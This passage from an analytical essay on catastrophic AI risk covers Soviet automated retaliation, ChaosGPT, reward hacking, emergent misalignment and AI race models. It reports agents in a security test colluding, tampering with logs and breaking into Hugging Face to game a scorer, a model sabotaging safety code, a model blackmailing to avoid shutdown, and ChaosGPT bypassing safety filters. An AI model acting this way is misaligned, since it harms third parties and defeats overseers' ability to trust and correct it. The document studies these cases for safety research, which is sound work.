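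Under the Soviet procedure, leaders who suspected an attack would send a preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible but did not order one. A reserve command post could then issue the launch order itself, but only if it confirmed that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the country had lost both its leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the people in the reserve post had. In what is often called the Dead Hand, the post would issue the order automatically once the conditions were met, perhaps with no human involved. Soviet officials did discuss this. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006) describes an internal document from 1985 in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party department responsible for military industry, complained about the lack of attention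 to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. The top leadership would activate the system in a crisis after notifying the adversary. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated in this mode, so someone would still have had to assess the situation before a launch.

Other accounts differ. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that interviews with former Soviet officials raised doubts about whether the system was ever fully deployed, but also the possibility that it was fully automatic. RAND describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since an officer in a bunker who could launch after the leaders had died would be acting without their commands but could still refuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's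 Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a description of Perimeter as a chain of if-then steps, one of which is a person deciding whether to press the button.

Podvig's account is the best supported because it draws on Soviet documents, but he warns that the record is fragmentary. It is well established that Perimeter existed and that an automatic mode was proposed, but not that the Soviet Union ever put machines in sole charge.

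Perimeter may have given people more time to think. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say that the system was designed to restrain the Soviet side. If retaliation was guaranteed even after a successful attack on Moscow, commanders had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. A fully automatic version might also have reduced the pressure to launch early, but it would have had to rely completely on its sensors.

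### Arms races and human judgement

The sensors were unreliable. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that automatically sent a combat-alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit ran a training programme on the combat computer to impress a visiting official, without warning his superiors. The system reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre. The command centre of the early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

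In the best-known case, in September 1983, satellite data indicated an attack by several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Podvig thinks this came less close to war than people say, because the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for actual explosions. But he also credits human judgement. Petrov knew that a real American attack would not consist of a few missiles and that the new satellites were unreliable, and neither fact was in the data that triggered the alarm. In Müller and Cannon's terms, Petrov stepped outside the frame, which Kahn's machine could not have done.

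People may also hesitate when the threat is real, and an automatic deterrent is supposed to prevent that. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which officials asked the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to push a button. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

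The Cold War is therefore mixed evidence about races. Rivalry led to tens of thousands of warheads and at least one serious proposal for automatic retaliation, but Soviet leaders apparently rejected the proposal despite a strong military reason to accept it. Competition can push states to build enormously destructive weapons without pushing them to give up the final decision to use them, at least when the people deciding expect to be among the victims.

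In a passage published by WTTW, the former American war planner Daniel Ellsberg argues that the actual war plans came close to being a doomsday machine. Planners had underestimated the deaths, partly because scientists did not describe nuclear winter, the effect of smoke from burning cities in the upper atmosphere, until the 1980s. If Ellsberg is right, two nations nearly built a doomsday machine inadvertently, which Kahn had said no nation would do. A review of Ellsberg's book by the Independent Institute adds that officials have little incentive to dismantle such a system, since they would lose the power that comes with controlling it.

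The fact that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war is also only weak evidence that the risk was low. Kahn thought that even a 1 per cent annual chance of accidental war would be unacceptable, because the situation could not continue indefinitely. At that rate, the chance of getting through 40 years without an accidental war would still be 67 per cent.

### ChaosGPT

A state that wants a doomsday machine has to persuade generals and budget officials to approve it, but a private individual doesn't. Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, regarded the time and effort needed to mobilise and move forces as a built-in safety feature. Software removes much of this effort, and within weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, somebody had told it to destroy humanity.

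*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how an open-source project bypassed an AI model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT. Its instructions were to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to try to influence people. It achieved nothing else, because it could not make effective long-term plans, break into computers, or survive and spread.

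The goal of destroying humanity was easy to state, so the only obstacle was the agent's limited ability to achieve it. This goal also conflicted with the instruction to live for ever, because the agent ran on computers maintained by people. It could follow both instructions only if it first learned to do without those people.

All three abilities that ChaosGPT lacked have since appeared to some extent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into real computers and kept going for days, and the experimental worm driven by a language model spread without help. None of these systems was trying to destroy humanity, and no published test combines all three abilities against alert defenders. But ChaosGPT's failure is no longer a good reason to expect a similar agent to be harmless.

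### Who would want general destruction?

Very few people would want an agent like ChaosGPT to succeed. Most violent people want something that requires the world to continue, such as territory, money or a different government. The philosopher Émile Torres has written about the exceptions, asking who would press a button that destroyed humanity. Torres's candidates include apocalyptic believers, people who think extinction is the only way to end suffering, extreme environmentalists, and individuals with a grudge against everyone.

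Some people do want to cause mass destruction. In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the attack killed 13 people and injured 5,800, and that its motive was to bring about the end of the world.

They are less convincing when they suggest that large groups of people might want to unleash AI to cause harm, citing the roughly 3 per cent of people who are sociopaths or psychopaths. Someone who doesn't care about other people usually still cares about himself, and he would die too. They also mention prominent technologists who welcome the idea of AI succeeding humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, has said that "we should not resist succession". This attitude could make someone careless about releasing a powerful system, but it gives him no reason to build one that only destroys,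 since a machine with nothing left to do after wiping out humanity would be a poor successor.

The number of would-be destroyers matters less than how many of them have the means. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. Suppose one person in a million would use such an ability to try to kill everyone. If those 30,000 are typical and independent, the chance that they include at least one such person is

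1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

If AI gave the same ability to 3 million people, the chance would be 95 per cent. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and most attempts would presumably fail, but the calculation shows how a very rare motive can become a practical problem as more people gain the ability to act on it.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that one motivated person with AI could do what previously required a team of experts. Needing a team is a safeguard, because every member has to be willing to help destroy the world, and any of them might change their mind, quarrel with the others or go to the police. An AI system that reliably obeyed its user would remove that safeguard.

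### Refusals and open models

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with mass violence, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures stop many people, particularly impulsive ones, but ChaosGPT's creator got around the filters in use at the time.

The protection is much weaker for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot see how it is used or take it back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If a company keeps a model's dangerous ability behind safeguards, everyone may therefore have access to a similar model about four months later. The lag is an average over general abilities, so it could be longer or shorter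 for dangerous ones. The largest open models also still need expensive hardware.

A person who wants to destroy the world might find it harder to keep an AI on that goal than to obtain the AI, because he has the same trouble controlling it as everyone else. If he rewards it for reports of damage, it may learn to write false reports, as Africa and Ting's models learned to overrate their own summaries. A model that has absorbed human values from its training text might also abandon the task partway through. But a system that strays from the goal of killing everyone could still kill a great many people.

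### Defenders and the physical world

Most people want the world to survive, so defenders have more money, more computers and usually better models. In computer security, they can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. But a four-month lead is useful only if they make the repairs in that time. The victims of the Slammer worm, for example, had not installed a patch that had been available for six months.

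Biology may favour the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a disease could spread around the world before anyone could mount an effective defence. They note that one variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection. Better models can help design vaccines, but people still have to make and distribute them.

The need for physical work also holds back attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Changing the sign of one term in its objective had turned a useful optimiser into a destructive one, with no change in its skill. But someone would still have to make the chemicals and use them as weapons, which is difficult. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained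 chemists, yet its attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

Kahn's machine did not have this problem, because its designers supplied the bomb along with the computer. A private individual would have to supply both, or find an AI that could obtain the physical means by hiring, deceiving or threatening people. Either would be much harder than breaking into a hospital's network, which an attacker can do remotely.

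## Does training produce narrow optimisers?

Developers trying to build something useful can accidentally produce a destructive system that pursues a much narrower objective than they had in mind. This happens to the programmers in Bostrom's paperclip story, who wrote down their machine's goal. Today's developers instead train a neural network by rewarding some of its behaviour, then try to find out what they have produced. Whether premise 4 holds without a malicious builder depends on how rewards change the system being trained.

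### From reward to goal

Developers may reward the wrong thing. The designers of CoastRunners wanted a race but rewarded points, so the boat collected points. Most rewards differ from the intended goal in this way, because a computer has to calculate them from something it can measure. For example, a passed test stands in for good software, and a high user rating for a true answer.

The gap does little harm until a system finds it. A coding model too weak to work out how the tests operate has to write the program its user wants, while a stronger one might alter the tests instead, which is a form of reward hacking. A developer can therefore use the same reward for several generations of models without trouble and then suddenly have a problem, because the newest model is better at finding gaps.

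A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so every reward the agent received was consistent with both reaching the coin and going right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still run and jump as well as before, but it had learned to go right.

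Some researchers object that this way of talking gives reward too large a role. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has argued that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without becoming what the agent wants. One of the simplest rules in reinforcement learning shows what he means. After each action, the training program changes the network's internal numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

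Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. ∇ stands for the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. If R is positive, the network becomes more likely to do the same thing in similar situations. Reward enters only as a multiplier, and the rule does not require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it. If developers stop the rewards after training, the system will carry on as before, so the boat would keep circling with the score switched off.

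Turner is right about the mechanism, so we cannot assume that a narrow reward produces a narrow goal. A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music, crave praise, or hate the piano. For the same reason, a developer cannot assume that an excellent reward will produce an excellent goal.

Some kinds of training may also favour systems that aim at the score. Suppose a model practises on thousands of different tasks, each with its own automatic grader. A trick that fools one grader won't work on the next, but finding out what each grader checks and satisfying that works on all of them. If this strategy succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and honest work on 60 per cent, and each round of training reproduces the two in proportion to their success, the ratio of score-seeking to honest attempts grows by a third every round. Score-seeking that started in 1 per cent of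 attempts would be in the majority after 16 rounds. Real training is much messier, and developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but the most successful strategy may then be cheating they don't detect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour well outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. It recommended dangerous things to users and said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If the training had simply produced a narrow goal, the model would have written bad code and otherwise behaved normally.

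The hostility depended on the context of the code as well as the code itself. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become hostile. A natural explanation is that the original examples made more sense as the work of a malicious assistant, so training strengthened whatever in the network produces malicious characters in general.

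Reward hacking can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

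These results make accidental danger more plausible, but the training did not produce paperclip maximisers. The model that wrote insecure code acquired something more like a bad character, with no obvious single aim, and did not try to produce as much insecure code as possible. The results also count against the idea that a mistake in one reward will affect only the behaviour being rewarded.

A model that researchers have altered with a few thousand similar examples may be a poor substitute for one that went through ordinary training. Narrow training leaves conspicuous traces of its subject throughout the network, even when the model processes unrelated text, and broader training may not. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because it used tasks from real training, although the researchers supplied the information about cheating.

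There is less evidence on instrumental goals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback, to test the hypothesis that direct reinforcement learning makes instrumental goals more common. In an early experiment, a model asked to make money pursued self-replication. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but a model's response to a test scenario is weak evidence of a lasting drive. The model may have been continuing a story about an ambitious AI, like the many in its training text.

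### Do the errors point in one direction?

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues were interested in the share of the error that comes from scatter, which they call error-incoherence:

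error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, as a competent pursuer of the wrong goal might. A value of 1 means that its errors follow no pattern. (For multiple-choice questions they used a related formula that compares probability distributions. Two other versions gave similar results.)

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked one question about being switched off.

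Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in software repairs, with the number of actions. Some increase would be expected, since models reason for longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split each model's answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the answers with longer reasoning were much more scattered. By contrast, instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

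Averaging several answers from o4-mini also helped, because it reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. If half of a model's error were variance at first, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance to about 3 per cent of the remaining error. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, because it can't take an action such as sending an email 32 times and average the results.

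Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made less scattered errors than small ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as scattered or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

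They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What the measure misses

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure doesn't reflect how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet nearly all its error counts as incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

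The measure for software repairs shows how serious this problem is. If a model's code passes a single test with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, then the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence on that test is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the success rate.

| Chance of passing the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
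|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Over many tests, the measure is an average of the model's success rates, weighted towards the tests it fails most often. A model can therefore look less coherent because it has started to pass some of the time on tests it used to fail every time. This might partly explain why larger models do not look more coherent on the hardest questions, although those results come from multiple-choice questions, where the arithmetic is more complicated.

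The critique also disputes the evidence on model size. When Hägele and colleagues tested Gemma 3, a family of Google models, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions as the models got larger, and rose slightly on the hardest. The critique adds that the small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about a capable system that aims at the wrong thing.

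The experiment found that longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers, but the questions themselves may cause this, whichever model answers them. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of a question's four answers, while a long one can make any of them seem plausible. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out, so the experiment does not establish the cause of the correlation.

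Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence: only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave would optimise one fixed quantity. That is true, but only a tiny fraction would produce grammatical English, and language models routinely do so. Training does not choose a system at random, and AI companies put a lot of effort into training agents that can stick to a task for hours or days.

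One of the paper's authors accepted part of the critique in a reply, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They say their most robust finding is the effect of longer reasoning and action.

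The author also mentioned that they had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. This kind of coherence matters more for the danger than consistency between attempts. An agent might choose a different bad plan every time it starts, and so count as highly incoherent, but carry out each plan competently for a week.

The tasks also had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe there was no serious gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They divide bias into two parts:

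bias = bias from a learned goal that differs from the training objective + bias from a training objective that differs from the intended one

They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the second part will come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models will make fewer errors of every other kind. Their experiments are therefore some evidence that models do not drift into steady goals of their own, but almost no evidence against failures like the boat in the lagoon. They say that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking.

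### A good start, then a runaway

Language models can also fail in an orderly way that looks very much like runaway maximisation. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) put two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in charge of simple simulations. Each model had 10 trials of 100 steps per simulation. At every step the model saw the full history and its separate rewards, and replied with a number or a pair of numbers.

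In one simulation, each of two models had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100 while random changes moved them up and down. The model could add to either quantity but not subtract, so when one was too high it had to wait for it to fall. It received a small reward for each unit it added and lost 10 points per unit of deviation once a quantity was more than 10 away from the target. Both models did well when there was only one quantity, but with two they often started well and then kept increasing one quantity without limit.

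In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to the target for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second at almost every step, and that quantity finished 227 above its target. In another trial, the additions grew from 15 to 20 to 25, until the model was adding 325 in a single step. In that step, it earned 325 points for the addition and lost about 110,000 for the deviation. The first quantity stayed within 10 of its target throughout the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print.

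In a different simulation, the model could divide 10 units per step between two goods, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving all 10 units to one good by the eleventh step, and it continued until the end. We calculate from the simulation's rules that the last 10 units earned about 0.94 points. If they had gone to the neglected good, they would have earned about 6.3 points and also reduced the penalty. A hint about balance in the instructions improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

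Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models' failures systematically resemble those of a runaway optimiser, so the models did not simply lose track or become incoherent. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a model usually did not recover once it had flipped into this behaviour.

The resemblance is real, but "optimiser" may be the wrong word. The models were given feedback showing that their rewards were getting worse, so they were not maximising those. Their effective objective may have shifted to the quantity they were pushing up, but the simulation with two targets set no limit on how much a model could add, so a system maximising that quantity could have added a million at once. GPT-4o mini went up by five each time, which looks more like continuing a number sequence.

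Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider this explanation. They suggest that a model may start to predict its next action from the pattern of its recent actions instead of from its instructions. Another of their suggestions is that training adds up different rewards linearly, which would teach models to put all their effort into one of them, for the same reason that a linear objective allocates all the land to one good. A later version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours the pattern explanation but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives.

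A system that escalates because it has been escalating is not an optimiser under either definition, since it doesn't choose actions for their score, but it could still empty a bank account. The experiment also shows that stating several goals, with limits, in plain language does not guarantee that a model will keep respecting them.

It is less clear how often this happens. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but report no overall failure rates, and in some trials the models succeeded to the end. The February 2026 revision still relied on the same two models, which date from 2024 and were small even then. Much newer models can work on a task for many hours, which would be hard if they regularly fell into such loops, although longer tasks also give them more chances to do so.

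### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A much larger case, involving more capable models and a real victim, occurred in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking a computer-security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Wijk and colleagues report that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared message board.

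Within four hours the agents found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the program that scored the test to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. The company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

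The agents broke into another organisation's computers, apparently to get better scores. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators concluded the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked. The agents do not seem to have been after money, revenge or control of the company.

This behaviour fits reward hacking better than the other explanations. A learned goal unrelated to the reward could have led the agents to pursue anything, but they targeted the scorer. Random error would not have kept hundreds of them working towards the same end for days. It looks like what Hägele and colleagues call bias, specifically the kind that comes from a gap between what a measure records and what people want.

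The agents' final goal need not have been a high score. One of the investigators described the incident as a major warning shot in a post on Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. If so, the agents' side-goals were instrumental, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict, but they served a task that would end when the test did. Such agents have much less reason to expand than a paperclip maximiser, though what they did was still a serious crime by human standards.

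Agents objected to the attack in writing and carried it out anyway, but at least one concluded that another agent's actions were malicious and declined to take part. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, and some of the roughly 500 others may have stayed out because they never read the relevant messages. Since all the agents had similar training, the refusal suggests that such training can produce both agents that act on their objections and agents that don't.

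This evidence calls for caution. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, but critics called the conditions of access too restrictive for an independent inquiry. noze also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which matters because the agents' written reasoning is the main evidence for their motives.

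It is also unclear how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, after such incidents, whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour. If so, a developer could in principle change the reward and see whether the behaviour goes away. If not, the developer would have to look for the cause elsewhere in the training, or in the instructions and tools the agents had during the test.

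### Complex models and single-minded behaviour

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), some months before the attack, that the classic account of dangerous AI misdescribes the systems people build. On that account, a model has a single, coherent, narrow goal and pursues it by calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex" and able to adopt a range of personas. Amodei still thinks power-seeking could arise in messier ways, but he objects to treating a tidy argument about incentives as proof that it must.

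Emergent misalignment supports his description. A model that becomes broadly hostile after learning to write insecure code has something like a character, and a theory of narrow goals would not have predicted this hostility. But a complex model is not necessarily safe, because it contains characters other than the one its developers intended, and training may bring out a bad one by accident.

Complexity can even contribute to single-minded behaviour, because a model's large and varied set of internal states can at times push it to pursue one end by any available means. Pihlakas and colleagues point to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers. The paper identifies patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm, and reports that these patterns affect what the model does, whether or not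 it feels anything. When a model repeatedly failed to pass software tests, the desperation pattern helped cause it to cheat. The same pattern played a part when a model blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down.

Some critics reply to Amodei that the psychology of present models is irrelevant. It is a fact about the world, they argue, that power and resources help with most large projects, and armies, companies and computer criminals all act on it. A system that never acted on this fact would not be capable enough for the most ambitious things people want from AI. And if somebody did build a powerful system that never acted on it, somebody else could build a stronger one that did.

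Amodei's defenders answer with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, but it would still just write the software, because training shaped it to do the things that produce good code, not to search all possible actions for the one most likely to get the code finished. People are often like this. Experts in most fields act on trained judgement rather than working everything out from first principles, and a person can find no flaw in an argument for seizing power and still be unmoved by it. But people also do a great deal of deliberate planning towards distant goals, as they did to put astronauts on the Moon.

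The two sides are partly answering different questions. Amodei describes what current training tends to produce, while his critics describe what kinds of AI are possible and which would outcompete the others. The complex psychology of existing models does not refute a claim about a future system built to be more ruthless. But the critics have not shown that training for capability must turn trained habits into an open-ended search for whatever works.

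The attack on Hugging Face does not fit either view well. The agents helped one another, raised ethical objections and in at least one case acted on them, which is roughly the complexity Amodei describes and unlike a paperclip maximiser. Yet for several days hundreds of them put a score ahead of all this. A model with no lasting narrow goal may still behave much as if it had one during a long task. In an ordinary conversation, its many dispositions can all affect the answer, and a person is there to object to it. When a task runs for days without supervision, the disposition that training has rewarded most heavily may be the only one that still affects what the model does.

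## What models and experiments say about races and safety

Developers could prevent some of these failures by checking what they reward, testing a new system for longer, and keeping it away from other people's computers until they understood it better. These precautions take time, which a developer with a close rival may decide it can't spare. Premise 5 depends on this pressure being strong enough to change what developers do. Economists and AI researchers have studied the pressure mostly with formal models, and two of them have also had people play a race game for money.

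### A race with one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

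A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival's victory. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an e of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

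Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

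The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the lead stays the same but the teams' attitude to losing changes so that enmity is 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

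Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, but it describes only the safest of several stable outcomes. If the teams choose at the same time and e is 0.4, the leader could also stay at a safety level of 0.2 while the follower takes no precautions. The leader would lose if it took more care, and the follower has nothing to gain from doing so because it loses anyway. The chance of disaster could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent. If the leader chooses first, the chance is 50 per cent.

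The alarming figures depend on high enmity. If a disaster would kill everyone, most people at a company would presumably much rather see a competitor succeed, so e would be close to 0. With an e of 0.05, a lead of 0.05 is enough for complete safety. High enmity is more plausible when the disaster would be limited, because a firm might recover more easily from an expensive accident than from losing its market. A government that feared domination by an enemy might have an e close to 1 even for the worst disasters. When competitors are tied, so that Δ is 0, the formula gives zero safety unless e is exactly 0.

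Firms could reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which every firm promises to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose e is 1, each firm pledges 80 per cent, and each regards the money going to those causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, the firms then behave as if e were about 0.29. With a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.68, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 32 per cent. This works only if the firms believe the winner will pay, and a firm with powerful enough AI might be able to ignore the courts.

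### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. The higher μ is, the more capability matters relative to skimping on precautions. The table applies their formulas to a case with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
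|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because the gap between the best team and the runner-up tends to shrink, and a team that is less likely to win has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

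In Polborn's (2025) model, by contrast, the danger arises because there are at least two competitors, and any further competitors make the players less reckless. So we can be more confident that having a rival increases the danger than that having more rivals increases it further.

More information usually increases the danger too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is cannot respond to a narrow lead by cutting precautions. The researchers add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This is a serious qualification because the teams in their model decide only once, so none can see what a rival does and respond to it.

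### When the risk-taker pays

Cutting corners may mainly harm the company that does it, for example if its product fails and customers leave. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind over many rounds. In each round, a player works either safely, at some cost, or unsafely and v times as fast. Players earn a little every round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. A player that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that loses it everything it has earned. Over time, players copy the strategies that earn the most.

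When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, the results depend almost entirely on v and p. Two safe players finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe players also split it, but they finish v times as fast and each keeps its half with probability 1 − p. Per unit of time, safety is therefore better for both when 1 > (1 − p)v, or

p > 1 − 1/v

This does not mean that players will choose safety. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe player gets half the prize or nothing, whereas an unsafe player gets all of it or half, and sooner. Safety spreads only if ½ > (1 − p)v × 1½, or

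p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, all players would be better off if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Above 78 per cent, unsafe development is so dangerous to the player doing it that safe development spreads without regulation.

When the chance of a setback is below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome for the developers as a group and warn that regulation could do harm. A 30 per cent chance of a setback may be acceptable for a firm that risks only its own money, but not if the setback would kill people who have no stake in the race. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the developers share the setback, but this still leaves out harm to anyone else.

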